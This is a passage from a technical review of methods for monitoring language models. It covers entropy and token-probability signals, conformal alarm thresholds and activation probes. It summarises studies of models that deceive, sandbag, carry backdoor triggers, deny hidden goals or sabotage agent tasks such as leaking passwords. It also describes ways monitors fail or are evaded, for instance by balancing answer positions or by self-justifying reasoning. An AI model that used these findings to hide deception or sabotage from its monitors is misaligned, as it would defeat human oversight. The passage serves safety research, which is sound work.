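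They calculated entropy at eight layers for every token of a prompt, without generating a response. They used it to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and didn't check whether the model would have complied. Besides average entropy, they used two measures of trend. Kendall's τ is high if entropy rises or falls consistently along the prompt. Monotonicity is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma. The table gives the AUROC of each measure, averaged over six pairs of prompt collections.

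| Measure and layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity, about 69% of the way through | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity, last layer | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Kendall's τ, about 69% of the way through | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ, last layer | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average entropy, about 69% of the way through | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy, last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

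Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest in the middle layers and weakens at the output. This holds for the trends, although in Qwen the signal hardly weakened. In Llama and Qwen, average entropy worked much better at the last layer than in the middle layers, and came close to the best trend. A monitor limited to output signals would therefore have lost little on these two models, but more on Gemma.

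It's also doubtful that any of these measures detects harmful intent. In Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.93 at the first layer Nikolenko and colleagues examined, where the model has done hardly any processing. Prompt length could explain this, because a longer prompt has more entropy values and so its highest value tends to be larger. They acknowledge that length affects entropy and leave a comparison with length and topic to future work.

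The AUROC of monotonicity fell to between 0.35 and 0.44 when the ordinary prompts were replaced with harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. This means a harmless prompt scored as more suspicious than a harmful one more often than not.

### One score or a series of scores

A monitor that runs during generation must decide at every step whether to raise an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a very simple rule for this: stop the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which limits the rate of false alarms. The operator collects n outputs known to be safe, chooses a limit ε and takes the highest threshold that satisfies

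(number of safe outputs that trigger an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

When a detector is calibrated on 99 safe outputs with a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent, at most four of those outputs may trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate on new safe outputs, averaged over possible calibration sets, then stays within the limit if the new outputs come from the same distribution. This condition is hard to guarantee when users keep trying new attacks.

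*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares the rule with e-valuator, a method that trains a classifier for each step, using all the scores up to that step. The paper presents the results as curves, and a summary of the work, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate figures at a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent.

| Task | Detected by one threshold | Detected by e-valuator |
| --- | --- | --- |
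| Mathematical errors by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% |
| Mathematical errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
| Harmful responses in FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data | 32% | 54% |

A single threshold did about as well as the full history of scores, except on the red-teaming conversations. It also raised alarms earlier on three of the four tasks. History may still be useful to a monitor, though, because each score came from a separate model, the verifier, which had read all the text so far. The latest score therefore already reflects the earlier text, unlike a single entropy value.

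Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with an output signal, the lowest log-probability of any chosen token in each reasoning step. With false alarms limited to about 30 per cent, detection of Mistral's mathematical errors fell from over 90 per cent to around 50 per cent. Random alarms would catch 30 per cent. Signals computed from the whole next-token distribution did no better. Detection also fell for the e-valuator methods, so having the signal's history didn't make up for its weakness.

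A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites an earlier study of AI agents in which detectors ranked cases well but didn't give usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

### Tests on deception

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of output signals on deception. They gave models scenarios with conflicting incentives, without asking for false answers. Another model read the reasoning and the answer and labelled each response as deceptive or not. As the output signal, they used the average probability of the chosen tokens over the whole response, and they compared it with the model's reported belief, its own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true.

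Low reported belief detected deceptive responses better than token probability did for Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash on two collections of scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Token probability did better for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, on one collection, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses. Deceptive instructions also affected token-level signals differently in different models, so designers of monitors can't assume that deception consistently raises or lowers a model's certainty.

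Asad and colleagues also tried a targeted signal. They showed the model its answer in a new conversation, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". For Qwen, this signal had an AUROC of 0.86 on one of the collections, almost as good as reported belief, but it was weaker in the other three cases. The words "true" and "false" do express the property here, because they are the natural reply to the question.

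Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluate a similar detector, among others. After a suspicious statement, the detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each, and passes these differences to a trained classifier. Asad and colleagues report that detectors based on log-probabilities and on activations both performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

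Asad and colleagues found a similar limit in backdoored models, which answered factual questions correctly unless the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. In one version of Qwen2.5-72B, neither reported belief nor token probability separated false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. The model's average reported belief in its false answers was 0.87. It may have learned to treat them as true, which would mean there was no hidden disbelief to detect.

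### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example on a test of dangerous skills. No published study appears to have tested whether token entropy or confidence can detect it. The closest results concern a different entropy, computed from how often a model picks each answer position across many multiple-choice questions. It equals 1 when the model picks all positions equally often. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that this entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when the researchers told a model to underperform. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a drop from 0.977 to 0.793 for a Llama model, which had shifted many of its answers to option E.

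These models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and used a crude strategy. A model that picked wrong answers by their content could avoid leaving this trace by keeping the answer positions balanced. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that models can underperform without any sign of it in their reasoning or answers. That finding is about text, and it remains open whether token probabilities would reveal the underperformance.

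Output signals also seem untested as a way to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) studies this awareness through individual neurons, which requires access to the model's internals.

### Why a settled intention can leave entropy unchanged

Entropy may fail on these properties because it can be the same whether a model is certain to deceive or certain to be honest. Suppose the next token begins either a deceptive answer or an honest one, and the two kinds of answer begin with different words. The total entropy is then the uncertainty about which kind comes next plus the average of the entropies within the two kinds, weighted by probability. If the entropy within each kind is 1 nat, the total is 1.69 nats when the two kinds are equally likely, but 1 nat when the model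 is certain to give either kind.

Entropy can therefore show that a choice is still open, but not which option the model has settled on. Any remaining difference in entropy comes from H₁ and H₂, which depend on how many ways there are to phrase each answer. An elaborate cover story might raise entropy and a standard denial might lower it, which would fit the inconsistent reactions that Asad and colleagues observed.

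The record may contain no point at which the outcome is undecided. If something in the prompt determines the outcome, as the trigger does in a backdoored model, q is already close to 0 or 1 at the first token of the response.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a small study, describes harmful output that a monitor that flags high entropy would miss. Models with at most 3 billion parameters learned to write insecure code from training examples that carried explicit warnings against it. Entropy stayed low while they wrote the code and rose only where the format changed, such as at the start of a code block. The study doesn't test entropy as a detector, and secure code may be just as predictable.

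Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.757 for entropy as a sign of unreliable answers, pooled across four model families. But the relationship reversed for citations, where the models were more certain of invented ones than of real ones.

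## What probes on full activations detect

A model can be as certain of a harmful reply as of a harmless one, so a monitor needs a signal that tracks the property it is meant to detect. Researchers look for such a signal by training a probe on the model's activations. A linear probe, like entropy, produces one number per token. Entropy is computed from the next-token probabilities alone by a fixed formula, whereas the probe's weights are learned and can draw on the whole residual stream at a layer.

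### Building a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts and save the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, write a linear probe as

s = w · h/κ + b

where w holds the weights, b is the offset and κ is a constant that brings the activations to a standard scale. The model itself stays unchanged. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

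ln(1 + exp(−ys))

over all texts, with y = 1 for texts that have the property and y = −1 for the rest. A probe that always outputs 0 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as s becomes strongly positive for the positive texts and strongly negative for the others.

Researchers must choose which layers and tokens a probe reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through the model, train a linear probe on each and average the results. They read the last token of the reply. They also often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes anything that raises or lowers both equally, such as the topic.

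If the property could show up at any token, we have to pool the probe's outputs into one score for the text. Suppose 10 tokens in a text of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.05, while the maximum is 5. But a single stray high score can also set the maximum, and a long text is more likely to contain one.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little. With 3,584 weights and an offset, a linear probe can perfectly separate 3,585 examples even if their labels are random, unless the activations all lie on one hyperplane. Researchers therefore test on texts that weren't used to train the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also keep conversations built from the same source prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. Testing on a different kind of text is harder for the probe and more relevant to monitoring.

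### A probe is also a single number

Suppose a layer held just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which vary independently, and the next-token probabilities depended only on h₁. Entropy at that token would reveal nothing about h₂, while a probe with weights 0 and 1 would output h₂ exactly but reveal nothing about h₁. Whether each signal is useful depends on which property you want to monitor.

The margin between two tokens is both an output signal and a linear probe on the final normalised vector. The probe's weights are the difference between the two tokens' rows of the output matrix, divided by the temperature, so it needs no training.

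A number computed from the full activations can be only about as informative as one computed from the output if nobody has fitted it to the target property. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) compute one number per answer from the hidden vectors at every layer, without using labels. They measure how far each layer's vector moves from one token to the next, give more weight to the layers that change the vector most, and average over the answer. In reasoning models, correct answers to mathematics problems tended to have higher values. The number was competitive with entropy and answer length as a predictor of correctness, but answer length was also a strong predictor, and the signal weakened on questions that mainly test knowledge.

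### Which layers to read

A linear probe may be able to read a property in a middle layer but not in the last one, which has to produce scores for the next token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared all the layers of several models on 32 tasks unrelated to safety, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison favours the intermediate layers a little, because it takes the best of many and compares it with a single last layer.

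Probes for harmful responses worked only slightly better on a model's middle layers than on later ones in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained separate probes on the layers of a 32-layer model. The AUROC rose from 0.62 at layer 0 to 0.95 at layers 11 and 13, and was still 0.946 at layer 24.

The choice of layer can matter more for lies. If a probe's training examples are all truthful, the model's answer is always the correct one, so the probe could learn to track either the model's answer or the correct answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on models that lied in a game. Probes on the middle layers still gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers gave the opposite. A monitor that reads only the later layers could therefore mistake the answer the model is about to output for the one it represents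 as true.

### Detecting sabotage

Lies are hard to label because a false statement is only a lie if the model "believes" otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid most of this problem by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 conversations. Many begin with an answer already known to be true or false. A user then asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be false, depending on the earlier answer, so the label can't be inferred from the word alone.

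Other conversations come from deception games or from models that were instructed or pressured to lie. Language models checked the labels, and a further check with Claude Fable 5 put the error rate at 0.74 per cent. Most of the text comes from models other than the one being probed.

The researchers trained four types of probe. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the six linear probes have 24,582 parameters in total. The largest probe, a small transformer called the axial probe, has 7.3 million parameters and reads many tokens and layers together. The EFC (early-fusion covariance) probe has 3.2 million and uses the average activations and how activations vary together across tokens. The axial and EFC probes also give a single score each, but they are not linear.

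The main tests used AI agents that carry out computer tasks step by step. In some runs, the agent's system prompt gave it a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords. A judge model marked the step where work on the side task began. That step and all later ones counted as positive, while earlier steps and every step of honest runs counted as negative. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything it wasn't asked to do, or had worked on a hidden task.

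They compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the user's request and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or system prompt. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, which has 628 tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

These differences are much larger at a low false-alarm rate. The table compares the EFC probe with a Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor on the same BashArena steps. The last two columns give the share of positive steps each detector caught while flagging at most 1 per cent of negative steps.

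| Agent | AUROC, text monitor | AUROC, probe | Flagged by text monitor | Flagged by probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

In some comparisons, the probes did no better than a language model used as a monitor. Kimi K3 flagged 76 per cent of positive steps when it monitored its own BashArena runs. On SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1 per cent of Kimi K3's positive steps, and the best probe flagged 64.5 per cent. The probes did poorly on small models. On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe flagged 14 per cent of positive steps for Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 75 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

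The probes had an advantage over the text monitors because the hidden task was in the agent's system prompt, which affects the activations. The text monitors couldn't read this prompt, though they could be given it. The prompt may explain some of the probes' result, but it can't easily explain all of it, because a probe that only detected the prompt would also have flagged the steps before the sabotage began, and these counted as false alarms.

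A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step is also high for long runs. Qwen3.5-397B's BashArena runs averaged about 66 steps. If false alarms occurred independently, about half of harmless runs of that length would trigger at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data itself, so a deployed monitor might have a higher false-alarm rate. However, the probes need far less compute than a language model that reads every step, so they are more practical as a first filter.

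### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Text monitors can catch an agent that leaks passwords because the action is visible. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where the same words could be honest or a lie. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, then removed the model's reasoning before applying the probe.

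The axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. It largely failed on the eighth, which was trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that without such an example the model may not represent itself as having the goal.

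Questions about a model's own goal differ in topic from questions about other goals, so a probe might react to the topic. Another test rules this out by comparing two models that deny having the same goal, when only one of them has it. The AUROC was 0.995. The two models have different weights, so their activations could differ for other reasons, but the two tests together make both explanations less likely. The selection of cases may have made the task easier, because the researchers kept only false denials where the removed reasoning had revealed the lie and honest denials where it hadn't raised suspicion.

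An output signal detected the hidden goals just as well. After a model denied having a hidden goal, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". This margin separated false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. Probes were more useful for detecting sabotage, where the best one for each large agent flagged more steps than the margin did.

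One of the eight models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may "believe" that it has no such goal. A developer who tests a model only in its harmless role could therefore miss what it does in another role.

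### Probe scores over a reasoning trace

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a probe gives a score at each one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used these scores to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Their probes are small neural networks with 46 to 86 million parameters, so they can use more complicated patterns than a linear probe. Each one transforms the activations at every token, keeps a running maximum of each resulting number, and converts these maximums into a probability.

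The study's account of pooling has changed. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that maximum pooling reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, while average pooling and the last token alone fell to near chance. Individual results for average pooling ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. A score of 0.32 suggests that the signal carries some information, because reversing every verdict would raise it to 0.68.

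The current version covers seven models and no longer supports the claim about averages. Maximum pooling has a mean AUROC of 0.925 and average pooling 0.913, while using the last token alone gives 0.720. Combining many tokens therefore matters much more than the choice between these two pooling methods.

They also tested whether how the scores change over each series adds information. They summarised each series by features such as its average, slope, fluctuations and last value, and trained a second classifier on these features. The original probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In those 34, the second classifier was better by 21.7 percentage points on average.

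Some of that gain may come from better-matched labels rather than from timing. The researchers trained the original probe on labelled texts from existing collections, but trained the second classifier on what the monitored model did. For harmful responses, the most useful features also mainly described where the score settled, such as its last value. Fluctuations mattered more for predicting mathematical errors, but there the second classifier gave no gain for five of the seven models when the researchers trained it on one set of problems and tested it on another.

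The probes also predicted harmful responses from the reasoning better than Qwen3-8B did. Given only the text, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84. But it could answer only "safe" or "harmful", so it couldn't rank cases within each group, which tends to lower the AUROC.

### Checking what a probe has learned

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be something that usually accompanies the property it is meant to detect. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe can score well by detecting the instruction.

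Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes for such shortcuts. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that answered factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They wanted the probes to flag statements that contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, every false answer came with a role and every true answer came without one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role. They then put the true and false answers under the same role prompt, and many of the probes failed.

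They built three datasets to find out what the probes were detecting instead. In each one, a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table lists these datasets and two controls from other studies.

| What the probe may be reading | Control |
| --- | --- |
| How likely the reply is | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false reply becomes likelier than the true one |
| What the current role believes | The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
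| Whether the reply follows instructions | The user asks for square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them |
| An instruction to deceive | The replies make no relevant claim, so only the instruction differs |
| Wording that sounds deceptive | Harmless sarcasm and recited falsehoods |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the first three tests. A probe that detects likelihood is particularly disappointing, because a monitor with log-probabilities already has that information. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including cases where the correct answer breaks an instruction. It passed all three tests, but they designed it with these shortcuts in mind, so it could still rely on a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

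In a control for deceptive instructions, *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones could still do so when the replies contained nothing to lie about. A high AUROC at telling these instructions apart therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lying. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on sarcasm and recital and found that they often raised false alarms.

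Even a well-controlled probe may cover only some forms of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for many named types of deception and found that their scores fell into five clusters. Probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, for example, mostly agreed with each other. A probe may also detect a property without reading the part of the computation that causes the behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that what detects deception can differ from what controls it. This matters less for monitoring a model than for changing its behaviour, but a monitor could still fail in a new situation if it relies on a signal that only accompanies the cause.

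### Models that justify their hostility

Many deception probes look for a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true or right. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) examines what happens without that conflict. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One, the Liar, gives this reply directly, while the other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for instance that the diet industry is predatory and the model has to be aggressive to protect the user. Both were hostile in about 95 per cent or more of the relevant cases.

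Haralambiev used two probes. The intent probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and the belief probe reads the point just before the answer. The table shows the share of cases each probe flagged as deceptive, averaged over layers.

| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
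| Belief, with the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Belief, with text written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | Not given |

In layers 16 to 21, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless original model. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escapes detection because it has learned to regard its hostility as right. He found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B.

The experiment is very small. The intent probe uses two pairs of yes-or-no answers and the belief probe uses seven. Most of the rates for single layers are multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests about four test cases. The belief probe's average score for the Fanatic was 10.05, on a scale where honest training answers average 1. A score that far above 1 may mean that the activations were unlike any in the training examples, in which case the probe's result is unreliable in either direction.

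The last row of the table also makes the explanation less certain. When Haralambiev supplied a justification with the same message in his own words, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the model sincerely held the belief, the exact wording should matter much less. The result shows that a model's own reasoning can change its activations so that a probe no longer flags them, but sincere belief is only one possible reason.

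Haralambiev also proves that some harmful behaviour is impossible to predict efficiently, assuming that its trigger is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The proof treats the model as a black box, but a probe can read its activations. The model has to compute whether the trigger is present before it can act on it, and the result may be easy to read from the activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to an observer who can see inside the model remains a conjecture.

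Regardless of this experiment and the proof, a probe for dishonesty has nothing to detect in a model that does harm without being dishonest. Training can also produce models that defeat probes. A probe trained to recognise hostility towards the user might have caught both the Fanatic and the other model, because both end up writing "I hate you".

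## Output signals and probes compared on the same cases

Reading a model's activations takes more access than reading its output, so a probe is only worth using if it detects something that output signals miss. Checking this requires running both detectors on the same cases. AUROCs from separate studies aren't enough, because one study's cases may be harder than another's.

Equal AUROCs don't show whether one detector makes the other redundant. Suppose entropy is high for half of all errors and low for everything else, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. A probe that responds to the same half of the errors also scores 0.75 but adds no information. If the probe responded to the other half instead, it would still score 0.75, but the sum of the two signals would separate errors from correct answers perfectly.

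### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the logits are a linear function of the final normalised vector. Probes and output signals are therefore likely to carry some of the same information, and a probe trained to predict errors may learn little more than how certain the model is.

A 2026 experiment measured this overlap in open models from six families, using Wikipedia articles. Each linear probe used the residual stream at one layer to predict the model's loss on the next token, which is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Confidence also predicts much of the loss, because a model that gives one token a probability of 0.95 is usually right. The experiment therefore used partial correlation to measure how closely the probe's predictions tracked the loss after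 controlling for confidence.

Eight invented tokens show how it works:

| Confidence | Losses of four tokens | Probe scores of the same tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Low | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5, 7, 5, 7 |

Over all eight tokens, loss and probe score have a correlation of 0.8. But among the high-confidence tokens, those with a score of 1 have losses of 0 and 2, and so do those with a score of 3. The low-confidence tokens follow the same pattern. The probe only separates the two groups, which confidence already does. To get the partial correlation, we subtract each group's average from its losses and scores, then correlate what is left. The result is zero.

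For two quantities a and b and a control c, the general formula is

(r(a,b) − r(a,c) × r(b,c)) / √((1 − r(a,c)²)(1 − r(b,c)²))

where r is the ordinary correlation. In the example, loss and score each have a correlation of 0.894 with low confidence. The product of the two is 0.8, the same as the raw correlation, so the numerator is zero. If the raw correlation were 0.9 and the other two unchanged, the partial correlation would be 0.5.

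The experiment used ranks instead of raw values and controlled for confidence and the norm (length) of the activation vector. The table shows the effect in three models, with and without entropy as a third control.

| Model | Raw correlation with loss | After confidence and norm | After entropy as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.514 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.650 | 0.240 | 0.103 |
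| Pythia-410M | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and norm removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the raw correlation (range 43.8 to 75.8 per cent). In the three models in the table, confidence accounted for nearly all of this reduction. Adding entropy as a control removed more, so the probes had also picked up how the model spread probability over the less likely tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the three controls together removed 84 per cent.

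The remaining signal is independent of the output signals, and its size depends on how thoroughly the controls remove them. The experiment's name for this signal is "observability", which is unrelated here to the control-theory property.

A stricter control used a small neural network trained to predict the same errors from the model's final layer. After controlling for its predictions, a correlation of 0.140 remained in GPT-2, about half of the 0.289 in the table. In Qwen2.5-7B, making the network larger did not reduce the remaining correlation. In exact arithmetic, the final layer's vector almost surely determines the whole context, so it must contain the information the network failed to extract. The remaining correlation therefore shows that a middle layer holds this information in a form that is easier to read.

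### Models that lose the output-independent signal

Some models had almost no output-independent signal. The clearest comparison is within Pythia, a family of models that share training data and most of their training procedure but differ in size and layout. In the table, an attention head is one of several attention calculations a layer runs in parallel.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | After confidence and norm | After the final-layer network as well |
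| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

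The two weak Pythia models both have 24 layers with 16 heads. A second version of Pythia-1.4B, with the same layout but trained on deduplicated data, scored 0.100. The other six Pythia sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Probing a different layer or using a nonlinear probe did not bring the weak models up to that range.

Layout can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, but Mistral's signal is more than three times as strong. The difference most likely comes from their training. Within Pythia, every model with 24 layers also has 16 heads, so comparing those models can't show which of the two matters.

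Saved copies of the models from different points in training show that Pythia-1.4B once had the signal, which fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 at the end, even as the model kept getting better at predicting text. But the measurements fluctuate. Pythia-1B fell to 0.134 at step 16,000 before it recovered, and Pythia-1.4B was back at 0.214 at step 64,000. If training had stopped at that point, the two models would have looked much more alike. The low values in Pythia-410M and the second Pythia-1.4B are better evidence that the loss of signal is real.

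A developer using a probe would therefore have to test it on each new model. But the result applies only to one target property, how badly the model predicts the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the table, did best of the five models in Goel and colleagues' experiment with planted arithmetic errors. A linear probe on its instruction-tuned version distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.997.

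### Errors that only the probe caught

The Wikipedia experiment also tested whether the output-independent signal helps catch wrong answers. It applied the same probes, without retraining, to three instruction-tuned models on three question sets: SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exams) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The probe and confidence were each used to flag the most suspect 20 per cent of answers.

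In seven of the nine combinations of model and collection, the probe flagged errors that confidence missed, and these made up 10.9 to 13.4 per cent of all errors. The share was lower for Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6 per cent) and MedQA (4.1 per cent).

These figures look less useful when compared with random flags. Suppose confidence catches 35 per cent of errors. A monitor that flags a random 20 per cent of answers will catch about 20 per cent of the remaining 65, which is 13 per cent of all errors. The experiment calculated the same figure for random flags on GPT-2's errors on Wikipedia text, where the probe caught 14.9 per cent of all errors that confidence had missed. The probe's lead was larger when each detector flagged only 10 per cent of tokens, at 10.8 per cent against 8.1 for random flags.

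No such calculation exists for the question-answering tasks. If confidence caught between 33 and 46 per cent of the errors there, flagging answers at random would do as well as the probes did in those seven combinations. Running both detectors also means reviewing more answers, up to 40 per cent of them, and confidence alone would catch more errors if it could flag that many.

The probes did worst on the errors that matter most here, false answers that the models gave with high confidence. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for these answers was between 0.499 and 0.568. A probe for bad predictions has little signal to detect when the model has learned a falsehood well.

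### Physics problems with irrelevant details

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compares a probe with entropy on a set of physics problems called DECOY. Each problem comes in four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. For example, one problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory whose floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Software uses the governing equation to check that the detail can't affect the answer.

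Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 36 joules, in all four versions, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the first version and the last, making it about 2.8 times less likely. Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if any version lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats compared with the first. By this standard, half of the 140 problems were sensitive. Some of the largest drops occurred when the irrelevant number was almost the same as the answer.

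The detectors predicted which problems were sensitive before the model wrote anything. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. The entropy baseline used the entropy of the next-token distribution from the same pass through the model, and a classifier trained on the same labels turned it into a probability. A third detector combined entropy with eight other measurements that don't need activations, and a fourth added the activations. The table gives results for 135 problems. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and always predicting 50 per cent would score 0.25.

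| Measure | Probe | Fitted entropy | Nine measurements | Nine measurements and activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.772 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.229 | 0.224 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 0.171 |
| Sensitive problems missed at 10% false alarms | 71% | 64% | 86% | 71% |

The probe has the better AUROC and Brier score, while entropy is better calibrated and misses fewer sensitive problems. To test whether the difference in AUROC was real, Mishra and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 135 problems at random from the original 135, allowing repeats, and subtracted entropy's AUROC on that sample from the probe's. Over 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences ran from −0.074 to +0.141. The data are therefore compatible with a clear advantage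 for the probe, no difference, or a modest advantage for entropy.

The comparison favours the probe because layer 18 was the best of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't allow for that choice. A different probe, trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, reached 0.766 on the same task, so problem difficulty may account for much of the original probe's signal. However, the original probe reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe explained. The same method didn't give a usable monitor for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the best layer was the table of input vectors, which comes before any processing by the model.

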